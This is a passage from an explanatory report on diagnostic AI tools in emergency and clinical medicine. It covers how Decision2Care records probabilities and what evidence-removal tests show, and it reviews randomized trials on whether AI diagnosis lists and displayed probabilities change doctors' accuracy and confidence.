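The controller logs each question, the information the model had, all the probabilities and the rule it applied. A reviewer can therefore return to any point and ask the question again.

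Bao and colleagues tested the system on the records of 546 past emergency admissions to Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, covering 12 diseases. If the system requested a scan the patient never had, it was told that none was available. Over five runs, it diagnosed an average of 86.5% of cases correctly and took a median of 2.2 seconds per patient. MIRA-v2, which uses language models, reached 86.1% to 91.7% depending on the model, but took more than 90 seconds. When the team replaced Jev with each of two other models, accuracy was 85.9% and 87.2%. One was a general language model whose token probabilities the team read directly, so a record of this kind doesn't require Jev.

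Accuracy varied by disease, from 99.9% for appendicitis and 92.0% for pulmonary embolism to 45.7% for pneumonia, although only 21 patients had pneumonia. Every patient had one of the 12 diseases, so the test covered a narrower range of conditions than clinicians normally see in an emergency department.

### The pulmonary embolism case

One patient had pain in the upper right abdomen shortly after gallbladder removal. From the history alone, Decision2Care gave cholecystitis, an inflamed gallbladder, a probability of 89% and pulmonary embolism 5%. The probability of embolism, the correct diagnosis, rose to 45% after an abdominal CT scan and 96% after a chest CT scan.

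The first list gave cholecystitis a probability of 89%, which was impossible because the patient no longer had a gallbladder. The history named cholecystitis as the reason for the operation, and the model apparently treated it as a current diagnosis. A doctor who saw the 89% could have rejected it at once, but one who saw only the final 96% would not have known that the system had started with an impossible diagnosis, or that the chest scan had more than doubled the probability of embolism.

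The case isn't typical. Bao and colleagues picked their examples from cases in which the list first gave a wrong diagnosis a probability of 50% or more, then ranked the right disease first after a test that guidelines recommend. Across all 546 admissions, the tests moved the right disease into first place in about 124 cases per run and out of first place in only four. In 1,009 of the 2,730 case-runs, at least one step raised the probability of the right disease by 20 points or more. The largest rise followed a guideline test in 75% of these case-runs, compared with about 30% expected by chance if actions were picked at random. The large rises therefore mostly came where a doctor would expect them.

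Bao and colleagues asked for the list separately at each recorded step, and it didn't affect which tests the controller ordered or which diagnosis it coded. At the end, the list ranked the right disease first in 93.3% of case-runs, while the final code was right in 86.5%. So in at least one run in fifteen, the list's top diagnosis was right and the coded diagnosis was wrong. One reason is that the list offered only 12 diseases and "other", while the code could be any diagnosis in the classification. A clinician who followed the list would also need to check the code.

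### What happened when the team removed evidence

Bao and colleagues tested which results the diagnoses depended on by deleting one source of information at a time from the completed records and rerunning the model.

| Information removed | Cases that had it | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CT reports | 303 | 24.4 points |
| Ultrasound reports | 146 | 16.4 points |
| Lipase and amylase (blood tests for pancreatitis) | 152 | 9.9 points |
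| Lipase and amylase, patients with pancreatitis only | 37 | 54.1 points |

Removing routine blood tests, the physical examination or the vital signs changed accuracy by no more than 1.3 points. The examination may still be useful, because the history or a scan may have contained the same information. The model also couldn't request a replacement for the deleted information, as it might have in a real work-up.

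A rerun also needs a baseline, because a model may give slightly different probabilities for the same question. When Bao and colleagues repeated their treatment questions unchanged, the probabilities behind the model's decisions to treat moved by 1.2 points on average, and 73 of 3,875 such decisions fell below the 50% threshold. If deleting a finding changes a diagnosis's probability by one point, the finding may have had no effect.

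Deleting one finding at a time can miss errors. If a referral letter repeats the D-dimer result, as in the earlier example, deleting just one copy changes little, and a doctor might wrongly conclude that the test hadn't mattered.

In *Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis*, Liao, Deng and Ren (2026) measured this gap in five small open models by showing them different combinations of findings from each case. Five medical reviewers examined 130 combinations with strong effects and judged 11 of them medically invalid. In one, the statement that a patient had not traveled recently increased support for Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disease. Testing findings one at a time caught none of the 11, and testing them in pairs caught four. The study searched combinations of up to three findings, so it can't show how many errors that search missed.

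The number of reruns rises quickly when findings are removed in combination. For a patient with 20 findings, removing each one in turn takes 20 reruns, removing every pair takes 190, and removing every set of three takes 1,140. At 2.2 seconds per rerun, one after another, these would take 44 seconds, 7 minutes and 42 minutes. At MIRA-v2's speed, even the 20 single removals would take half an hour.

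Removing a finding also differs from reversing it. Liao and colleagues note that deleting "no chest pain" leaves the model without information about chest pain, but doesn't indicate that the patient has any. Bao and colleagues tested both changes. Accuracy fell to 59.4% when they withheld the history, and to 22.2% when they replaced the decisive results with normal ones.

### Which diagnoses to send for review

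After each work-up, Decision2Care answers one more yes/no question about whether its proposed diagnosis is the main reason for the admission. Bao and colleagues used the probability of "yes" to decide which cases a clinician should review. A 70% threshold exempted about half of the cases from review.

In the run they examined most closely, which was also the most accurate of the five, the system got 71 of 546 diagnoses wrong. It kept 269 cases, 265 of them (98.5%) correct, and sent the other 277 for review. Those 277 included 67 of the 71 errors, so a clinician reviewing them would have found about three correct diagnoses for every wrong one.

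Nearly half of the cases the AI kept were appendicitis, which it almost never got wrong. It was correct in 97.1% of the other 139 cases. Bao and colleagues didn't assess whether the confidence scores were calibrated, and they say each hospital would need to set and validate its own threshold. The scores did respond to missing evidence, with the share of cases kept falling from 49.7% to 35.1% without the history, and to 4.2% when normal results replaced the decisive ones.

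### The four confident errors

All four errors not caught in review involved the gallbladder, bile ducts or pancreas. In each case, the system's confidence was between 23% and 47% before a single imaging report and rose to between 72% and 85% after it.

| Recorded diagnosis | Decision2Care's diagnosis | Result without the imaging report |
|---|---|---|
| Pancreatitis caused by gallstones | Cholecystitis | Still wrong |
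| Cholecystitis | Gallstones without cholecystitis | Correct |
| Cholecystitis | Blocked bile duct | Correct |
| Cholecystitis | Bleeding into the abdomen | Correct |

In the pancreatitis case, an ultrasound report described the findings as compatible with acute cholecystitis, and the system adopted that diagnosis without ordering the blood tests for pancreatitis. Adding the patient's lipase result didn't correct the diagnosis, but it lowered the confidence to 62%, which would have sent the case for review. The bleeding case is debatable because the CT scan, taken the day after the patient's gallbladder operation, did show a collection of blood. The system described the scan correctly but missed the reason for the admission.

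The record made these errors easy to locate, but Bao and colleagues already knew that the diagnoses were wrong. A doctor with a new patient doesn't know whether the system's diagnosis is wrong, and a sharp rise in a disease's probability after a scan is usually a good sign. CT reports raised the probability of the right disease by an average of 21 points. She can tell from the jump which report to reread, but not whether that report led the system to a wrong diagnosis.

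### Who has used the record

Only the research team went through the diagnostic records. Three intensive-care clinicians, all co-authors, instead reviewed the system's predictions of whether patients would die. They first made their own predictions for 72 patients. They then saw the system's prediction, which records it had read and the probabilities behind its actions, but not what had happened to the patient.

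The clinicians rated the prediction as at least defensible in 182 of 216 reviews. The team had deliberately included many wrong predictions. Of the 72 predictions about death within 90 days, 33 were wrong, and these accounted for 99 of the reviews. Only 34 ratings were unfavorable, so the clinicians must have found the wrong prediction at least defensible in at least 65 of those 99 reviews. This may be reasonable, since deaths are hard to predict and at least two of the three clinicians were also wrong in 20 of the 33 cases. But a clear record didn't reliably alert experts to a wrong answer. The study also didn't measure whether the record changed their minds.

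### How well clinicians judge probabilities

A clinician needs a rough idea of how far a probability should move to notice when it has moved too far. Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, surveyed 553 US doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in primary care, about half of them doctors in training. For four ordinary cases, respondents estimated the probability of disease before a test, after a positive result and after a negative one. A panel of physicians set the reference ranges from published research. A fifth question gave all the numbers for an invented disease and required only arithmetic.

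Rodman, Buckley and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses*, put the same questions to GPT-4 100 times each. The table gives the median answers:

| Disease and test | Before: evidence | Before: clinicians | Before: GPT-4 | After positive: evidence | After positive: clinicians | After positive: GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
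| Pneumonia, chest X-ray | 25–42% | 80% | 72% | 46–65% | 95% | 95% |
| Breast cancer, mammogram | 0.2–0.3% | 5% | 1% | 3–9% | 50% | 8% |
| Poor blood supply to the heart, exercise test | 1–4.4% | 10% | 3% | 2–11% | 70% | 69% |
| Urinary infection, urine culture | 0–1% | 20% | 26% | 0–8.3% | 80% | 90% |
| Invented disease | 0.1% (given) | – | – | 2% | 95% | 2% |

The clinicians' estimates were too high in every case, and experienced doctors did little better than those in training. The errors would affect treatment, since 72.5% of respondents would still have given antibiotics for pneumonia after a negative X-ray.

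Much of the error came from the clinicians' estimates before the test. In the pneumonia case, a positive X-ray has a likelihood ratio of about 2.6, according to research. That raises a 33% probability of pneumonia to 56%, but it raises the clinicians' 80% to 91%, which is close to their actual answer. A doctor who starts with such a high estimate could see a correct list, decide that it understates the risk of pneumonia and override it. If the tool showed its starting probability, she could at least see that her estimate differed from the tool's before the X-ray.

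The clinicians also updated some of their estimates incorrectly. They kept the probability of breast cancer at 5% after a negative mammogram, which should have lowered it. After a positive exercise test, their estimates implied a likelihood ratio of about 21, but the evidence supports 2.0 to 2.7.

GPT-4 had a smaller average error than the clinicians before testing and after negative results. After positive results it was better in two cases, about equal in two and worse in one. In the exercise test case, its median estimate rose from 3% to 69% after a positive result. That implies a likelihood ratio of about 72, so GPT-4 overreacted even more than the clinicians did. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) would give such a revision about three points out of five, because it moves in the right direction but doesn't properly account for the strength of the evidence.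 Most clinicians who saw this jump would have had little reason to object, because their own median estimate after the same result was 70%.

GPT-4 did worse than the clinicians on the urinary case because the question called the condition a urinary infection. The patient actually had bacteria in his urine without symptoms, and some clinicians recognized this. The model seems to have favored a diagnosis because the text named it, as with the planted hints and the ultrasound report that misled Decision2Care.

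GPT-4 is several generations old, and newer models may do better. The 2026 calibration tests described earlier don't settle this, because they measured confidence in a finished diagnosis, not how far a single result should move a probability.

### Number formats and reading time

Natural frequencies, which are counts of people instead of percentages, make this arithmetic easier to follow. Morgan and colleagues' invented disease affects one person in 1,000. The test detects every case but is positive in 5% of healthy people. In a group of 1,000 people, the one with the disease tests positive, and so do about 50 of the 999 without it. Only one of the roughly 51 people who test positive therefore has the disease, or about 2%. Most respondents put this probability at 95% or more.

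The same method works for the mammogram example in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), which assumes that 1% of women have breast cancer, that mammograms detect 80% of cancers and that 10% of healthy women test positive. Of 1,000 women, 8 with cancer and 99 without it would test positive, so about 7% of those who test positive have cancer.

Morgan and colleagues didn't test whether clinicians do better with counts, and both examples involve one disease and one test. A list of five diseases that changes after each of ten findings would need a new set of counts each time. The statement "Of 100 patients like this, 96 have an embolism" is also true only if the tool is calibrated, which Bao and colleagues did not check for Decision2Care's 96%.

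Training might help as much as a new format. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) notes that medical students may learn about test accuracy, but that training in using probabilities with patients is lacking.

Any format has to be quick to read. Decision2Care answers an average of 233 typed questions per patient, far too many for a doctor to go through during a consultation. The intensive-care clinicians took a median of 1.2 minutes to review each mortality prediction, after spending a median of 3.4 minutes on the patient's records and their own prediction. At 1.2 minutes each, the 277 diagnoses that Decision2Care sent for review would add about five and a half hours of work, or more for a clinician who didn't already know the patients.

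## Whether seeing a diagnosis list changes doctors' diagnoses

A doctor can follow every change in a list and still make the diagnosis she would have made without it. To test whether AI suggestions change diagnoses, researchers usually give them to some doctors and not to others. The results range from no effect to a gain of 45 percentage points, and the AI's own accuracy explains only part of that range.

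### A ten-item list

Harada, Katsukura and colleagues (2021), in *Efficacy of Artificial-Intelligence-Driven Differential-Diagnosis List on the Diagnostic Accuracy of Physicians*, tested a plain ranked list. In January 2021, 22 physicians at Dokkyo Medical University in Japan read 16 vignettes about real patients who had been admitted to hospital within a day of an outpatient visit. An automated interview program had taken the patients' histories, and half of the doctors also saw its top ten diagnoses. All the doctors had two minutes per case to write up to three diagnoses, and an answer counted as correct if any of them was right.

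The researchers chose the cases so that the list contained the right diagnosis in eight of the 16, which fixed the AI's score at 50%. Doctors with the list were correct in 57.4% of cases and doctors without it in 56.3%. The trial was small, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from a loss of 10 points to a gain of 12.

The average combines two opposite differences. When the list contained the right diagnosis, 84% of answers from doctors who saw it were correct, compared with 73% from those who didn't. When the list lacked the right diagnosis, 31% of answers were correct with the list and 39% without it. Neither difference is statistically significant, but if both are real, a list would improve overall accuracy if it contained the right diagnosis in more than about 41% of cases. A list that contained it in 80% of cases would raise accuracy by 7 or 8 percentage points. The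 overall result is therefore weak evidence about more accurate tools.

Both groups read histories that the program had collected, so the trial isolated the effect of the list. Harada and colleagues suspect that a good history matters more than the list. The British trial of the abdominal pain program also suggests this, since more than half of its gain came with a structured form.

### Who copied the list

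*Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses* (Harada, Katsukura and colleagues, 2021), a second analysis of the same answers, counted how many of the doctors' diagnoses also appeared on the AI's list.

| Diagnoses that matched the AI's list | Doctors who saw the list | Doctors who did not |
|---|---|---|
| All diagnoses | 70.2% | 55.1% |
| Doctor's first diagnosis | 80.1% | 69.9% |
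| Doctor's third diagnosis | 61.7% | 43.1% |
| Interns | 79.3% | 52.5% |
| Residents | 69.9% | 54.6% |
| Attending physicians | 63.7% | 56.4% |
| Doctors who trusted the AI | 78.0% | 55.0% |
| Doctors who did not trust it | 60.8% | 55.2% |
| Cases where the list had the right diagnosis | 84.1% | 70.9% |
| Cases where it did not | 56.1% | 39.9% |

Doctors who never saw the list agreed with it more than half the time, so the best measure of copying is how much more often doctors who saw it agreed, which is the difference between the columns. That difference was 27 percentage points for interns and 7 for attending physicians, who had finished their specialist training. Most residents and attending physicians said they worked out their own diagnoses before looking at the list, while most interns looked at it soon after reading the case.

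The list had about as much influence when it was wrong (16 points) as when it was right (13 points). Some doctors said they had sensed that certain lists were wrong, but they still copied from them. Every diagnosis was a wrong one from the list in a quarter of interns' answers and 9.4% of attending physicians' answers. The figures for interns are rough because only three interns saw the list.

### An open chat window

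In late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 US physicians, about half of them still in training, an hour to work through up to six vignettes (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024). All the physicians could use their ordinary reference sources, and half could also ask GPT-4 whatever they chose. The cases came from real patients and had never been public, so GPT-4 could not have been trained on the answers.

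The main outcome was a score for written reasoning. Doctors named three possible diagnoses, gave the findings for and against each, and then chose a final diagnosis and up to three next steps. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 2 points, with a confidence interval from −4 to 8. Both groups took about the same time. GPT-4 working alone, with a prompt the researchers had refined, had a median score of 92%.

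The final diagnosis was worth only 2 of the 19 points, so the score mainly reflects how well a doctor sets out the evidence. This gives an advantage to a model that fills in every box at length. For the final diagnosis, the odds of a correct answer were 1.4 times as high with GPT-4, but the confidence interval (0.7 to 2.8) ranges from a modest harm to a large benefit.

All 22 doctors whose chat records survived had used GPT-4, so lack of use does not explain the result. Inexperience might explain it, since 14 of the 50 doctors had used the chatbot once or never before the trial. Goh and colleagues suggest training doctors to write better prompts or building the prompts into the software.

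### AMIE and 302 published cases

In *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models*, McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025) tested AMIE, a Google language model adapted for diagnosis, on 302 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and scored the lists of diagnoses that doctors wrote. Two of 20 US internal medicine physicians read each case, and both first listed three to ten diagnoses without help. One then revised their list using search engines and reference works, while the other revised theirs with the same resources and could also use AMIE. Doctors used AMIE through a chat window, with a suggested opening question about the ten most likely diagnoses and the reasons for them.

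| | Right diagnosis in first place | Right diagnosis anywhere on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors before any help | 15.9% | 33.6% |
| Doctors after searching | 24.3% | 44.5% |
| Doctors after using AMIE | 25.2% | 51.8% |
| AMIE alone | 29.2% | 59.1% |

Doctors who used AMIE included the right diagnosis in their lists 7 percentage points more often than those who used search, but ranked it first only 1 point more often. Their lists were also slightly longer, averaging 7.6 diagnoses compared with 6.9 after searching, which may account for a little of the gain.

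The AMIE group also started from a lower baseline. Specialists who marked the lists found the right diagnosis on 29% of its unaided lists, compared with 37% in the search group. Doctors then added the right diagnosis in 73 cases with AMIE and 37 with search, and dropped it in 11 cases with AMIE and 12 with search. AMIE may therefore have helped more than the final scores suggest.

AMIE alone still did better than the doctors who used it, although they could see images and tables that it could not. According to McDuff and colleagues, doctors tended to stick to their first lists. The study's design may have encouraged this by making them commit to a list before they saw AMIE's.

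### AI as first or second opinion

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) varied the order, using the same six cases and scoring as Goh and colleagues. Seventy US physicians took part in December 2024 and January 2025. A custom version of GPT-4 gave five diagnoses ranked by likelihood and seven next steps. It could also produce a table that combined the doctor's diagnoses with its own, marked who had proposed each one, and summarized the evidence for and against it.

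Twenty-seven doctors saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. Another 43 answered first, using ordinary references, then pasted their answers into the AI system and could revise them. The first group's average score was 85%. The second group averaged 75% before using the AI and 82% afterward. The AI alone averaged 87%.

The 3-point difference between seeing the AI's analysis first and seeing it second was not statistically significant. Doctors who saw it first did score about 9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, and that difference was significant. Among doctors who saw it second, this part of the score rose in 36% of cases and fell in 8%.

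Some of the second group's improvement may have come from reconsidering the case, because those doctors were compared with their own first attempts. The first group had no earlier attempt to revise, so its lead over the 75% baseline is better evidence that the AI helped.

The doctor's diagnoses also influenced the AI's. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when the system had received them beforehand and 3% of the time when it had not, even though the model was instructed to ignore the doctor's answers when forming its own. A doctor who finds her diagnoses on such a list could easily mistake this for independent confirmation.

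Everett and colleagues credit the system's design for the improvement over the earlier trial. That explanation is reasonable, since doctors without AI scored about the same in both trials, and so did the AI alone. But the trials were a year apart, and nobody randomized doctors between them. The later participants also had more experience with chatbots, as only 9% had never used one, compared with 16% in the earlier trial.

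### ALLIANCE: faster, surer, no more accurate

ALLIANCE tested Prof. Valmed, the certified medical tool, with 82 physicians from seven institutions in Germany and Norway. About a quarter were rheumatologists. All the physicians diagnosed three published cases: Cogan syndrome, dermatomyositis (which inflames the skin and muscles) and familial Mediterranean fever (an inherited disease that causes repeated attacks of fever). According to the trial registration, Philipps University Marburg's *Evaluation of a Retrieval Augmented Large Language Model as a Diagnostic Copilot*, the control group could use any resource except a language model, and reviewers marked the answers without knowing which group each doctor was in.

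MedPage Today reports that the doctor's leading diagnosis was correct in 33.3% of cases with Prof. Valmed and 35.0% without it. At least one of the doctor's diagnoses, of which there could be up to three, was correct in 49.2% of cases with Prof. Valmed and 39.2% without it, but this difference was not statistically significant. Prof. Valmed alone got the leading diagnosis right in 33.3% of cases and at least one diagnosis right in 47.6%, almost the same as the doctors who used it.

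The clearest benefit was speed. Doctors took an average of 94 seconds per case with Prof. Valmed and 206 seconds with their own resources. The time saved is not an obvious gain, because the tool was wrong in two cases out of three and the study's exploratory analysis suggested that doctors relied on it too much.

Doctors also gave a probability for each of their own diagnoses. After they used Prof. Valmed, their average confidence rose from 39% to 57% and their accuracy from 22% to 33%. Confidence rose more than accuracy, so the doctors became more overconfident even though they were more accurate. The control group was overconfident too.

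The study used only three cases, all rare diseases, so its accuracy figures depend heavily on which cases the researchers picked. A tool that always solved one case and never the other two would score 33.3%. The result is therefore better evidence of how doctors behave with a fallible tool than of Prof. Valmed's general accuracy.

### A list in a working clinic

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer version of AMIE in a primary care clinic at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. Between April and November 2025, 100 patients with urgent but not emergency complaints described their symptoms to AMIE by text chat, up to five days before their appointments. A physician watched each chat and never had to stop one. The clinician seeing the patient received the transcript and a summary, including AMIE's list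 of possible diagnoses.

Ninety-eight patients kept their appointments. Eight weeks later, three physicians who had not seen AMIE's lists reviewed the patients' records to establish the final diagnoses. AMIE had ranked the final diagnosis first in 56% of cases, in the top three in 75%, and on its list of up to seven in 90%. Other physicians, who did not know the source of each list, rated AMIE's lists and the clinicians' lists as similar in quality.

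The study had a single arm, so every patient used AMIE and there was no comparison group. It can show that patients will complete the chat, how often the list contains the final diagnosis, and whether busy clinicians read it. Clinicians returned surveys for 60 visits and said that in 16 of them they had not had a chance to read the transcript or summary. They thought AMIE had definitely or probably changed what they did in 57% of the other 44.

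Those answers don't show whether the list changed a diagnosis or improved one. The clinicians also received a detailed history, which alone could have altered the visit. They wrote their own lists after receiving AMIE's, so those lists can't show what they would have diagnosed without seeing AMIE's.

The lack of a comparison group also affects the accuracy figures. In 52 of the 98 cases, the final diagnosis rested on a clinician's judgment without a confirming test. If AMIE's list had swayed the clinician towards a wrong diagnosis, AMIE would have been counted as right. Its accuracy tended to be lower in the 46 cases with a confirming test, but the difference was not significant and those cases may have been harder.

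In a randomized trial, every clinician would receive the same history, but only half would also receive the list. The trial would need about 200 patients in each group to detect a rise in correct diagnoses from 80% to 90%.

### Why the results differ

*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) tested 97 participants, mostly French kidney specialists, on up to ten difficult vignettes. One group answered each case, then saw suggestions from GPT-5 and could revise their answer. The other group had no AI.

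| Trial | What counts | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harada and colleagues | Any of three diagnoses | 56.3% | 57.4% | 50% (any of ten) |
| Goh and colleagues | Written reasoning | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| McDuff and colleagues | Any of up to ten diagnoses | 44.5% | 51.8% | 59.1% |
| Everett and colleagues, AI first | Written reasoning | 75% | 85% | 87% |
| ALLIANCE | First diagnosis | 35.0% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
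| ALLIANCE | Any of three diagnoses | 39.2% | 49.2% | 47.6% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | Any of three diagnoses | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |

Doctors gained little from an AI that was no better than they were, as in the Dokkyo trial and for the first diagnosis in ALLIANCE. When the AI was much better, doctors sometimes gained more, but not always. In the trial by Goh and colleagues, GPT-4 scored 18 points higher than the doctors, who gained only 2 points. In the kidney trial, GPT-5 scored 40 points higher and the doctors gained 20. When a doctor's first answer was wrong and GPT-5's suggestion was right, the doctor corrected the answer in only 85 of 178 cases.

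Any AI looks better when the control group has no other help, as in the kidney trial. The control groups in ALLIANCE and in the trials by McDuff and colleagues and by Goh and colleagues could look things up. The choice of comparison makes a large difference in McDuff and colleagues' results, where doctors who used AMIE ended 18 points above the average unaided score but only 7 points above those who had searched.

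Comparing the same doctors before and after they see a list can exaggerate the benefit further. In the kidney trial, doctors in the AI group gained 32 points, from 25.4% to 57.5%, but ended only 20 points above the group without AI. Their first answers were worse than that group's, perhaps by chance or because they knew they would get help.

**Case difficulty.** A list adds little if doctors already know the diagnosis, or if neither they nor the AI can work it out. It can help most with rare diseases that the AI recognizes and doctors seldom see. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* (2026) reports that accuracy rose from 42% to 69% among mid-career orthopedic doctors and from 59% to 83% among senior ones after they saw one leading diagnosis and five alternatives. But the doctors diagnosed the same 40 cases twice on the same day, and could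 not consult references in the first round. Difficulty can't explain why Everett and colleagues found a benefit and Goh and colleagues did not, because both trials used the same cases.

An early list influences doctors more than a late one, which helps only if the list is good. Interns at Dokkyo, who read the list early, copied more of it than senior doctors, who read it late. Everett and colleagues found that showing the AI's analysis first worked better, at least for the final diagnosis and next steps. The form of the advice also matters. In the experiment in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), radiologists who saw a differential diagnosis did only 2.5 points better than those without AI (confidence interval −4 to 9), even though the researchers gave the differential group credit for a correct answer anywhere in the top five.

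Less experienced people often have more to gain from AI. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues (2026) found that 77.5% of students' leading diagnoses were correct with a language model, compared with 32.4% without one. In ALLIANCE, a trial run by some of the same researchers, qualified doctors gained nothing on that measure. According to the 2025 preprint by Roemer and colleagues, students with the model took 505 seconds per case, compared with 287 for the others, and did better than the model alone. The ALLIANCE doctors worked faster with AI than without it, and only matched the AI alone. This contrast suggests that the students used the extra time for useful checking, but doesn't prove it, because the two trials used different cases.

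Experience may matter mainly because it changes how much more accurate the AI is than the doctor. Mid-career and senior orthopedic doctors gained almost the same amount, 27 and 24 points, and Bentegeac and colleagues found no clear difference by years of experience, although their trial was too small to rule one out. Training in using AI can also matter. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a trial by Qazi and colleagues in a lower-middle-income country, where doctors with this training scored 71.4% with a language model and 42.6% without it.

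Lists tend to look more useful when a study also counts correct diagnoses ranked below first. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) tested a list that changed while the doctor was talking. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 voice consultations with simulated patients. The correct diagnosis was among the three given in 74.6% of cases with the list and 62.3% without it. The first diagnosis was correct in 57.0% of cases with the list and 47.8% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. One of the researchers works for the company that makes the tool, and the doctors without it could not look anything up.

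Whether doctors or a model score higher can depend on the measure. *Impact of Large Language Model Assistance on Radiologists' Diagnostic Performance* (2026) compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, with qualified radiologists on 127 brain tumors. The radiologists' first diagnosis was correct more often than the model's (69.3% vs. 50.4%), but the model's top three diagnoses included the correct one slightly more often (85.0% vs. 80.7%). The model worked from written radiology reports, while the radiologists had only selected images and basic patient details.

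Under top-three scoring, adding the AI's suggestion in third place doesn't lower a doctor's score, and third place is where the Dokkyo doctors copied the AI most. In a clinic, each extra diagnosis may lead to another test, so the higher score is useful only if the added diagnoses are worth investigating.

### Which studies displayed probabilities

None of the six main studies describes a display with the AI's probability for each diagnosis. The Dokkyo doctors saw ten diagnoses. McDuff and colleagues' sample output from AMIE is a numbered list of diagnosis names, and Everett and colleagues' system ranked its five diagnoses by likelihood without giving percentages. Goh and colleagues' doctors could have asked GPT-4 for percentages, but the study didn't require them to. The probabilities in ALLIANCE were the doctors' own. Cusacovich and colleagues report that their live assistant classed some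 suggestions as highly likely, but they don't mention percentages.

In interviews with McDuff and colleagues, some doctors said that AMIE should indicate when it was unsure, because this would affect how much they trusted it.

In the clinic study, AMIE produced probabilities internally during each conversation, but Brodeur and colleagues kept its working notes from the clinicians because the notes were too long to read before an appointment. The researchers later found that AMIE's confidence had risen during the conversations whether or not its final list was right, so seeing the probabilities would have done little to help clinicians decide which lists to distrust.

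## Whether showing probabilities adds anything to the list

The trials of diagnosis lists don't show whether a percentage beside each diagnosis makes the advice more useful. To find out, researchers would have to give two groups of doctors the same diagnoses in the same order and show the probabilities to only one group. The AI would also have to be right in some cases and wrong in others, because a probability can make both good and bad advice more persuasive.

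### The experiment that would isolate the numbers

Suppose such an experiment gave these invented results:

| AI's first diagnosis | Doctors correct with the list alone | Doctors correct with the list and probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 80% | 85% |
| Wrong | 40% | 20% |

If the AI is right in 80% of cases, both groups of doctors are correct 72% of the time. Showing probabilities then appears to have no effect on average, because the gain when the AI is right offsets the loss when it is wrong. This may have happened in the Dokkyo trial.

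The probabilities also have to resemble those of a real tool. A well-calibrated tool gives low probabilities to many of its wrong diagnoses, which can warn doctors to doubt them. If researchers make the numbers up, they can measure how strongly doctors respond to a number, but not whether the response is useful. Researchers should also show each case with probabilities to some doctors and without them to others, because otherwise one condition could have harder cases than the other.

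A before-and-after comparison also needs a control in which people look again without AI, because they sometimes change their minds on a second look. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), trainee radiologists read mammograms and then reassessed them with AI. Their confidence changed in 19.2% of readings and their classification in 9.7%, but the study had no such control, so the AI may not have caused all of these changes.

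### Seven skin diagnoses

*Human-computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues, 2020) compared several ways of showing advice. The 302 participants, from 41 countries, were mostly dermatologists, with some trainees and general practitioners. They chose one of seven diagnoses for each image of a pigmented skin growth. They first answered alone, then saw advice in one of these forms and could change their answer.

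| What participants saw | Change in accuracy | Average time per image |
|---|---|---|
| AI's probability for each of the seven diagnoses | Up from 63.6% to 77.0% | 4.6 seconds |
| AI's probability that the growth was malignant | No improvement | 5.2 seconds |
| Similar images with known diagnoses | No improvement | 16.5 seconds |
| Share of earlier human raters who chose each diagnosis | Improvement | 4.5 seconds |

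Tschandl and colleagues had no group that saw the seven diagnoses in order without numbers, so their study can't show how much of the 13-point gain came from the percentages and how much from the ranked list. A second look can't explain the gain, since participants also looked twice with the two kinds of help that brought no improvement. The seven probabilities show a leading diagnosis and the order of the others, whereas "84% malignant" doesn't tell a doctor whether a growth is a melanoma or another skin cancer. The researchers suggest that a single malignancy figure could suit a simpler decision, such as whether to take a biopsy.

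Participants changed their answers more often when the AI gave its leading diagnosis a much higher probability than the participant's own. When they kept a diagnosis that the AI did not rank first, the AI had usually ranked it second or third. Participants therefore seem to have used both the probabilities and the order. However, large gaps in probability probably occur more often on clear images, where participants might have noticed their mistake anyway.

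Less experienced participants tended to gain more, although the correlation was weak (−0.18). The least experienced group changed 26.0% of their answers, while experts changed 14.7%. Experts gained 13.4 points on images where they had been unsure, but showed no clear change where they had been confident (−0.7 points, confidence interval −6.8 to 5.4). These figures are rough because the researchers inferred confidence from how quickly people answered, and only 15 participants had more than ten years' experience.

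The team also tested wrong advice by taking images that the AI had diagnosed correctly and swapping its probabilities so that a random wrong diagnosis ranked first. Among 155 participants, a median gain of 9.5% with the real output became a median loss of 6.3% with the altered output, and participants at every level of experience did worse. This shows that a confident wrong list can mislead experts, but not whether the percentages made the list more misleading, since nobody saw the same wrong list without them.

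Later work on skin images has not filled this gap. Yan, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology*, report that a newer system, PanDerm, improved non-dermatologists' differential diagnosis by 16.5% across 128 conditions, but they only compared diagnosis with and without the system's help.

### Two studies of displayed certainty

Few studies have tested the effect of the probabilities themselves. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 45 studies published up to May 1, 2025. Of these, 34 examined the clinician's expertise, 19 examined explanations, and only two examined the effect of telling clinicians how certain the AI was. The count of two depends partly on the review's rules, which excluded 222 studies for having too few participants and counted the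 skin experiment as a study of explanations.

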